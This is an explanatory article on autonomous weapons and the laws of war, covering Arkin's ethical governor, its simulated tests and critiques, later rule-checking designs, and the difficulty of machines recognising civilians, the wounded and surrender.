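# Building self-preservation or the laws of war into military AI: proposals and objections

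## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the two proposals

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of the public argument is about whether governments should ban these weapons and how closely people should supervise them. In a smaller body of work, engineers and neuroscientists ask whether designers could make an armed or otherwise powerful machine safer by changing how it makes decisions. Some want to write the laws of war into the machine's software. Others want to give machines a stake in their own survival, hoping that harm will then matter to them.

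### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Defense Department's, which covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The department put this definition in its 2012 policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, and kept it almost intact in the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change makes little difference because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition includes weapons that a person watches and can override, provided they need no further input to attack.

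The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In its account, a person launches the weapon, which then strikes when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape of a tank. The person therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

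Both definitions depend on who selects the target. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous under either, because a pilot watching a video feed picks the target and decides to fire. Nor is a drone whose software only steers the final stretch after a pilot has picked the target, a technique that soldiers in Ukraine use widely. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

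Other software only advises people. It finds or ranks possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the AI-assisted targeting in the war in Iran this way.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, so in practice they operate as semi-autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that US Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The directive requires most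 projects to pass a demanding senior review, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed meaning.

### The laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs, chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols, that limit how armies fight. Four of their principles recur in discussions of autonomous weapons.

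- Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on an ammunition truck but not on the bakery next to it.
- Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who could destroy one parked army lorry only by shelling the crowded market around it must hold fire.
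- Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that attackers must take to check a target and spare civilians. A planner who can bomb an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home, should not do it at noon.
- A person who is hors de combat is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and so protected from attack. A rifleman who has thrown down his weapon and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target, although he was one a few seconds earlier.

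Rules of engagement, unlike the laws of war, are a military's own orders on when its members may or must use force in a given mission. US policy lists them as a separate requirement. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who use these weapons must comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. Commanders may make their orders stricter than the law but not looser. For example, the law lets a soldier shoot an armed enemy who has not noticed him, but the orders for a peacekeeping mission may forbid him to fire until someone fires at him. Orders also change from one mission to the next, so a machine built to obey them would need new instructions each time.

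### Two proposals

The first proposal is to encode the prohibitions in the laws of war, together with the mission's orders, as constraints that software checks before the weapon fires. The best-known design is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks a proposed attack unless it satisfies these constraints.

The second proposal is to build a machine that monitors its own internal condition, such as its energy or temperature, and acts to keep that condition within the range it needs to keep functioning. Advocates hope that a machine with this stake in its own survival could go on to treat damage to others as something to avoid. They are concerned with robots and AI in general more than with weapons.

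The two proposals are hard to combine, because Arkin's first reason for expecting robots to behave better than soldiers is that a robot does not have to protect itself.

### The argument from human failings

The case for building the laws of war into machines starts from how soldiers behave. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually deploy autonomous robots in them. He is convinced that machines can behave more ethically than human soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training, and much of what drives them to it (fear, anger, frustration, the wish to avenge dead friends) need not exist in a machine. If a robot followed the law more reliably than the soldiers it replaced, fewer civilians would die, and Arkin considers that reason enough to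 build it, even if it still made mistakes.

He gives six reasons for expecting this. A robot need not shoot first when it is unsure what it sees, because a commander can accept losing it. Its sensors may eventually outperform human senses, for example by using radar that penetrates walls. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement. They can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin cites this tendency as a partial cause of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot that serves alongside soldiers could also record and report their violations, which might discourage further violations. Arkin presents all six as expectations about future machines, "despite the current state of the art".

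For the human side of the comparison he relies mainly on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% of them said they had mistreated non-combatants, meaning that they had hit or kicked someone, or had damaged or destroyed Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third said that commanders should allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. On several questions Arkin gives separate figures for the two services:

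| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

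These numbers are disturbing, but they support the argument less directly than they first appear to. Most of them measure attitudes. The only figure on the troops' own conduct is self-reported, and it counts kicking a civilian and breaking a door together. The survey also gives no rate of unlawful killing, which a comparison with an autonomous weapon would most need. It supports Arkin most clearly on causes, since troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as troops with low levels. But the same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat, so anger may partly reflect their experience of combat.

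Arkin also cites evidence that points the other way. In one set of US Army interviews from the Second World War, only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance to. Historians have since disputed the 15% figure. If it is roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill at all, and a machine would not share that reluctance unless someone built it in.

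The argument shows only that the human standard is low enough for a machine to beat, not that any machine has beaten it, and Arkin says it is too early to tell whether the work will succeed. The "daunting problems" he lists include putting international protocols into a form that a machine can reason with in real time, telling combatants from non-combatants, and making clear who is responsible when a robot kills. Critics add that obeying rules is not the same as exercising moral judgement.

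### How far autonomous attack has gone

Weapons that pick their own targets predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security argues that it already met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly find and attack targets without operator control.

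Two reports from 2026 go further and describe deaths. The first, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026), concerns a test two years earlier. Its source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator Mode", with instructions to destroy anything in a given area. Nobody watched the attacks through the drones' cameras. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, operators flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

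The claim thus rests on the word of one man with a commercial interest in the technology and on an inspection afterwards. Small Wars Journal, which places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no such weapons. Later articles have treated the claim less cautiously, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states the deaths as fact. If the account is accurate, it matters a good deal for the first proposal. Software instructed to destroy everything in an area would not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one, so compliance with the law would depend entirely on the commander's judgement that nobody else was there.

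The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. The original report is Andrew Kramer's *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Other outlets retell it, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall on the way.

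They infer autonomy from physical evidence. Russian drones from this and other attacks in the city had no antennas and carried a small commercial Nvidia computer. The computer from the petrol station attack was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images on it for navigation, as well as code showing the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from photographs, which do not show what the software did. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

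Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. It was meant to strike when something matched a target profile, which is how the ICRC describes autonomy. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that it was semi-autonomous because the operators had chosen one station and the tanks there formed a "specific target group". The deaths also raise a problem for the proposal to encode the law in weapons. The drone's software did not mistake the three people for soldiers. Local air defence officials say that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and an army that wants to hit those has no reason to install a filter that would forbid it.

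Less contested uses are spreading quickly. Ukraine is expanding its use of interceptor drones that automate 95% of the work of bringing down Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to Zavadska's *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (2026). Because the targets are uncrewed, the question of distinction hardly arises. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units also fly an autonomous drone from one private maker.

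In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

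## A software filter that checks each attack against the laws of war

Arkin's ethical governor sits between a robot's control system and its weapons and can block any attack the control system proposes. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after James Watt's steam-engine governor, which kept the engine within safe limits.

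Other software finds the targets, steers the robot and plans the mission. The governor separately checks each attack against the laws of war just before a weapon fires. Because it needs little interaction with the rest of the system, engineers could add it to many different robots.

### The condition it enforces

Let P be the set of all responses a robot could make. Let U be the part of P that contains the unethical lethal responses, meaning uses of lethal force that break an encoded rule. Every response ρ that the robot carries out must satisfy

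ρ ∉ U

so that nothing the robot actually does lies in the forbidden set. The control system may still propose an attack that belongs to U. The governor then replaces the attack with the null response, which is to do nothing. In the later account by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, it may also substitute an acceptable alternative. Either way it reports the broken rule to the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and it alerts the operator.

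A robot that never fired would meet this condition, so the condition limits wrongful attacks without requiring the robot to achieve anything. In practice, U also depends on the robot's rules and evidence. The filter can allow an attack on an ambulance if nobody has encoded a rule against it, or if the sensors misidentify the ambulance as a troop carrier.

### Evidence and rules

The governor needs facts in a form it can use in logical reasoning. The robot's perception software assigns each thing it detects a class p, such as "combatant", and a number λ for how certain the classification is. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class, and the robot may attack a target only if λ reaches τ. If λ is below τ, the robot could try to get a better look.

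A component called the evidence generator combines these readings with the mission's map and any outside intelligence. It produces short statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility or inside a kill zone (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks). It updates these statements every time the control system proposes a response, so a convoy that drives up to a hospital can stop being a permissible target within moments. The designers left open how the robot should weigh outside intelligence against its own sensors.

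The rules themselves are records in a database. This is the prototype's rule on cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings devoted to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

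The descriptions let the governor show an operator why it blocked an attack. The software evaluates the logical form, which is true when the robot has identified its target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark. When it is true, the robot must not fire. This is a rough translation of the law, which protects the landmark itself. The encoded rule forbids attacks on anything close to the landmark, and somebody has to decide what distance counts as close.

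Rules drawn from the laws of war stay in long-term memory and apply to every mission. Changing them takes a special "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory for one mission at a time. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. The prototype uses a simple logic that joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not". Arkin and colleagues see no need for anything much deeper in a military robot, because they think the law and the orders are fairly clear about what is required and forbidden.

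### The order of the tests

The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility, which Arkin handles through a separate component called the responsibility advisor. It then goes through these steps:

1. The control system proposes an attack, and the evidence generator produces its statements.
2. The governor checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
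3. It evaluates every active prohibition, and all of them must be false. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It evaluates the active obligations, and at least one of them must be true.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with little civilian harm, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great.
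6. Only then does a final gate, the "lethality permitter", pass the command to the weapon.

If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, an attack gets through steps 3 and 4 only when

(not F₁ and not F₂ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

is true.

The laws of war mainly tell armies what they may not do, so an attack that passes step 3 is only one that the encoded law does not forbid. The reason to carry it out has to come from a person. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* describes the test in step 4 as a search for a "human-generated obligation" to engage. A robot with no obligations in its memory can never fire. If the orders require attacks on convoys but do not mention single vehicles, the robot will not fire on a lone enemy lorry on an empty road, even though attacking it would break no prohibition.

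A missing order makes the robot hold fire, but a gap in the prohibitions can let it make an unlawful attack. If the database lacks a rule, or the map lacks a mosque, the governor detects no violation and does not block the attack. Step 4 also leaves no room for mercy. Once an obligation applies and the other tests pass, the robot attacks, even when a soldier under the same orders might find a reason not to.

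### Limiting civilian harm

Step 5 draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are proportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce them.

The governor searches through weapons and release positions, starting with the weapon that is most effective against the target. It considers each position from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards those that would break a prohibition. It then estimates the "carnage" (building damage and casualties) from each remaining position and keeps the least harmful one. If the harm is still too great for a target of that importance, or if no lawful position exists, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapons remain, it blocks the attack.

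This table determines what counts as too great:

| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Military necessity here means how important it is to destroy the target, and a human assigns it, as Arkin explained to Weng (2017) in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*. The values in the table are hypothetical. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, and at level 5 any amount of civilian harm is allowed, although the prohibitions still apply. The table relies on weighing civilian harm against military advantage on fixed scales, and whether this can be done is disputed.

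The team invented the weapon figures too. For an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, the prototype used these:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

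### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator for autonomous robots. In both scenarios described here, a fixed-wing drone flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. There are no important targets in the area, so the military necessity is 2. The programmers made the control system propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor.

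In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The control system proposes an attack. The evidence generator reports that the target is a group of soldiers, that the drone has identified it, and that it is inside a kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The prototype counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark. Both conditions of the cultural-property rule are therefore met, and the governor blocks the attack. It sends the reason to the planning software, which informs the human commander.

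Most people would probably welcome that result, but the software protects the soldiers because of where they are standing and does not recognize that they are at a funeral. If they had buried their comrade in an open field, this prohibition would not have applied, and the governor would then have checked whether its orders required an attack and how many civilian mourners the weapon might kill.

In the second scenario the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack at once, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true, so the governor searches for a place to release a GBU-12. It discards positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, and those from which it would damage the apartment building, because the harm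 would be too great for a target of this importance. It finds a position that spares both buildings, but no position spares everyone, and the taxi's occupants would probably die. At level 2 the table permits low civilian harm, so the governor allows the strike.

At level 1 the table would have forbidden the same strike. The governor consistently applies choices that people made, so what happens to the people in the taxi depends on whether someone entered a 2 or a 1, and on the team's earlier decision to count a few deaths as "low".

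The search accepts the first weapon whose expected harm is tolerable, so it minimises harm among the release positions for that weapon but never compares it with smaller weapons. By the team's invented figures, a Hellfire endangers non-combatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, and might well have spared the taxi. Each Hellfire has only a 20% chance of success, but the drone carried four. If each shot is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, compared with 90% for a single bomb. A commander who took the duty of precautions seriously would at least consider accepting the lower chance to save the people in the taxi. Programmers could fix this fairly easily, but the search as described does not do what "minimises civilian harm" implies.

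The rules for nearness also differ between the two scenarios. The target's position in the cemetery was enough to block the attack, whereas near the hospital only predicted damage to the building counted. If the team had written the hospital rule like the cultural-property rule, the filter would have blocked the attack on the convoy. Either rule is a defensible way to protect a hospital, and the law does not settle which to use, so the outcome depended on the team's choice.

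### What the simulations took for granted

The demonstrations show that the program applies its rules in the intended order and can report which rule stopped an attack. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue that people are unlikely to accept a machine that overrides an important value and cannot explain why, and they count the governor among the few systems that can justify their decisions.

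The demonstrations are much weaker evidence for Arkin's larger hope that robots will fight more lawfully than soldiers. The designers wrote both the rules and the test cases. The scenarios include no human crew for comparison and do not produce an error rate.

Most importantly, the simulator gave the governor the identity of each target. The team called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of the research, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supply the necessary information up front. Arkin and colleagues concede that such identification is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expect machines to surpass people at it eventually. The governor cannot correct a confident mistake by the perception software. If that software labels a wedding party as a group of soldiers, the governor applies the rules for attacking soldiers.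 Much of the governor's value therefore depends on how often machines misidentify people. In the simulations, the team also assumed a correct map of protected sites, reliable blast estimates and a sensible judgement of the target's importance.

Arkin told Weng that his team never tried to build all the laws of war into the system, only those relevant to specific missions such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would limit the system to high-intensity fighting, such as wars between states, and keep it out of counter-insurgency. The team also kept machine learning out of the military design because it feared that a robot in the field would broaden what it treated as a target.

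These limits are sensible, but they weaken the original argument. Arkin's main evidence that soldiers break the law is the Army survey of troops in Iraq, who were fighting insurgents, and Arkin says the governor is unsuitable for that kind of war. Soldiers may behave just as badly in a war between states, but the survey provides no evidence of that.

### What became of the project

The Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant after Arkin proposed it in 2006. According to Communications of the ACM, the grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he suggested that the amount might reflect how much the subject interested the department.

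Some of the money paid for an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Arkin (2009) summarises the results in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army. Of the respondents, 56% considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, two thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. A governor gives a robot something like that ability, although an operator can override the governor. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked robots, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

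According to the same report, the team completed all its goals, but the result was a prototype in a simulator. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such work and get "little or no feedback", and the magazine found it unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the design. The project ended around 2010. Arkin later told Weng that he had never intended the system to be used in the field and had hoped others would take up its core ideas.

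Arkin himself adapted the governor for healthcare. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that carers miss the expressions they would normally rely on and the relationship suffers. Arkin's "intervening ethical governor" monitors a patient and a carer together, using guidelines from occupational therapy in place of the laws of war. If one of them starts shouting or walks out, the robot speaks or gestures to calm things down. In early 2017 his group was testing it on people aged 50 or older, before any trial with patients. The task is easier in one respect, because the robot has more time to reason than a weapon would. But this governor has to initiate actions, whereas the military version mainly reacts to proposals from other software.

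### Later designs

Other civilian researchers built related systems that address particular weaknesses of the governor. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed the "consequence engine", which simulates how each available action would affect nearby people and robots, then picks the action with the best score. Unlike the governor, it can detect when doing nothing would let someone come to harm. It also ran on small physical robots. Dennis and Fisher describe a third system, ETHAN, with a case study on unmanned aircraft. It is designed for emergencies in which every plan violates some principle, and it ranks the plans by the principles they would violate. Its developers used model checking, a method that examines all the states a program can reach, to confirm that ETHAN accepts a violation only when every alternative is worse. This is stronger evidence than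 two worked scenarios, though it too leaves the system's perception unverified.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea of an ethical governor to robots that handle objects, combining a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists Arkin's governor among its closest antecedents but objects that such systems judge only single actions or short plans. A robot could pass every check and still drift into bad conduct over time, so the paper's framework adds up deviations across a whole course of behaviour. Arkin addressed a related problem with a second component, the ethical adaptor, which restricts a robot's weapons after harmful mistakes.

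Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School took a different approach. Their 2013 paper, *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, dismisses the kind of moral reasoning pursued at Georgia Tech as an "as-yet unrealized engineering goal" that would need strong artificial intelligence. This criticism applies better to Arkin's wider ambitions than to the governor, whose logic is elementary but which needed a breakthrough in perception.

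The researchers propose putting the ethical limits into the mission orders instead. They divide a mission into phases with fixed rules for moving from one to the next, so that people can test every path through the orders before launch. For instance, if an enemy submarine flees into a protected marine preserve, the pursuing vehicle either abandons the mission or refers the decision to a commander. The researchers also point out that there are few civilians underwater, which makes distinction and proportionality much easier there than on land or in the air.

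A later version, built with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, addresses the problem of false evidence. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) presents four simulated naval missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship against pirates, and responding to a decoy. In the decoy mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signature of a warship. If a swarm of robots reacts at once, it attacks the hospital ship and commits a war crime. If the orders require a human to confirm the identification first, the attack does not happen. Arkin's governor would not have prevented this mistake unless other evidence exposed the trick, because its rules protecting hospitals would not apply to a ship that the sensors confidently identified as a warship. The naval design avoids the mistake by giving up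 autonomy at the moment of attack, which is a substantial concession.

Two newer proposals are closer to the governor in form. The simulated autonomous weapon in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) may act only under encoded rules of engagement, one of which requires its target classifier to be at least 88% accurate overall. This makes Arkin's assumption about identification an explicit condition, but a classifier that just meets it would still be wrong about one time in eight on its test data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that machines execute rules of engagement and mission plans as legal clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For designated kinds of attack, force would require a separate "allow" verdict from the legal software of each officer named in the clause, so that one compromised component could not authorise it by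 itself. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

The Pentagon's research agency has begun to pay for the kind of evidence that the MissionLab scenarios could not provide. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military use would be and how ready an autonomous system is for it. These benchmarks might eventually show whether a filter like Arkin's works outside a simulator, but they would not themselves stop a weapon from firing.

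## Recognising civilians, the wounded and people who surrender

Every rule in a filter like Arkin's governor contains a term such as "combatant", "hospital" or "surrendered", and the rule has no effect until other software matches that term to sensor data. The governor's certainty threshold offers no protection when that software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification.

### Four hard cases

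Sensors capture contours, features and gestures, not legal status. *Targeting People* (2019), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, calls these "proxy indicators" for human beings. A uniform is a good proxy for a soldier on a conventional battlefield, but the proxies fail in four common situations.

A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target, but only while he does so. A mechanic who buries a bomb beside a road in the morning regains his protection at some point after he goes back to repairing cars, but lawyers disagree about when. He looks the same on camera whether or not he is protected, and footage of him digging may not show whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain.

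A fighter without a uniform is a lawful target even though he looks like the civilians around him. Carrying a rifle doesn't show that someone is a fighter in places where many civilians carry one.

A wounded soldier is hors de combat only if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself and he has stopped fighting. A soldier who keeps firing with a shattered leg is still a lawful target. It may be unclear whether a soldier lying motionless beside a gun is unconscious, dead or taking aim.

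Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt, so a machine that follows this rule must have a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots lack three things they would need to apply the principle of distinction. The first is adequate sensors. Cameras, infrared detectors and lasers may establish that something is a human being but reveal little else. The second is a definition of "civilian" that a computer can apply. The law does not supply one, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 Protocol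 defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The third is the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what the sensors detect, which a robot would lack even if its sensors were excellent. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, which can detect a radar and check it against a database but cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

He also complains that lawyers have mistaken Arkin's governor, which takes identification for granted, for research on distinction.

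Sharkey's point about sensors is now weaker. He expected only limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, but software can already pick out people, vehicles and some weapons in ordinary video. The lack of common sense also looks less permanent now that general-purpose AI models can describe a scene and reason about it, although a small drone may not have the computing power or time to run one. The missing definition is a harder problem, because even a better camera would not show whether the man digging by the road is taking part in the war.

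One reply is to use these weapons only where the problem hardly arises, such as in anti-submarine warfare, where each ship also has its own acoustic profile. This is convincing for those settings, but it doesn't solve the problem for a drone over a town. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more hopeful about the technology in general. It accepts that modern autonomous weapons have "very real limitations" but regards the weapons as a further step towards less brutal warfare.

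### Whether a machine would notice a surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that autonomous weapons will, at least in some settings, distinguish military targets from civilian ones very accurately. He asks whether they would also detect when those targets surrender. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could never do this, but he expects it to remain difficult for decades.

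Part of the difficulty is perceptual, because a weapon must recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Sparrow imagines a weapon that counts any body-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if a radar reflection typical of a firearm appears within half a metre of it. This test might work quite well for finding soldiers, but a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands would still meet it.

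The task is harder because the signals for surrender vary with context, including the country and type of unit, so the machine has to recognise an intention. In Sparrow's analysis, people who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands. They also intend the enemy to understand this, and they intend to make it so plain that failing to notice would be unreasonable.

People who appear to surrender may also be pretending. Feigned surrender is a war crime known as perfidy, but soldiers would be tempted to try it against a drone that always held fire when they raised their hands, then pick up their rifles when it left. A weapon that learned to discount raised hands would kill people who were sincerely surrendering. Sparrow adds that a drone cannot take prisoners. If no troops are nearby to do so, soldiers who sincerely surrendered to it might be entitled to rejoin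 the fighting after a reasonable time, and armies could come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

How reliable the machine must be depends on the moral standard. Sparrow considers three:

- The machine does as well as real soldiers in the field, the standard Arkin defends.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check.
- It comes close to perfection.

If the rules exist to reduce suffering, robots need only meet the lowest standard, since any improvement on soldiers saves lives. But if people who surrender have a right not to be attacked, an army that sends a robot owes them at least as much care as one that sends soldiers. Sparrow leaves the choice open but thinks robots may fall short of even the lowest standard for some time.

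That standard may not be very high. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 Australian military cadets to watch short clips and decide whether to shoot a person who produced either a gun or a harmless phone or camera. The 54 cadets who watched clear video chose correctly 77.6% of the time, and the 27 who watched darker, blurred video did so 69.4% of the time. Most mistakes came in a series of clips with an unusually shaped camera, where the cadets were wrong 38.9% of the time in clear video and 51.0% in blurred video. They were usually confident even when wrong. The figures are only a rough guide to soldiers in the field, because the cadets were students using a computer mouse, few had seen combat, and nobody in the clips surrendered.

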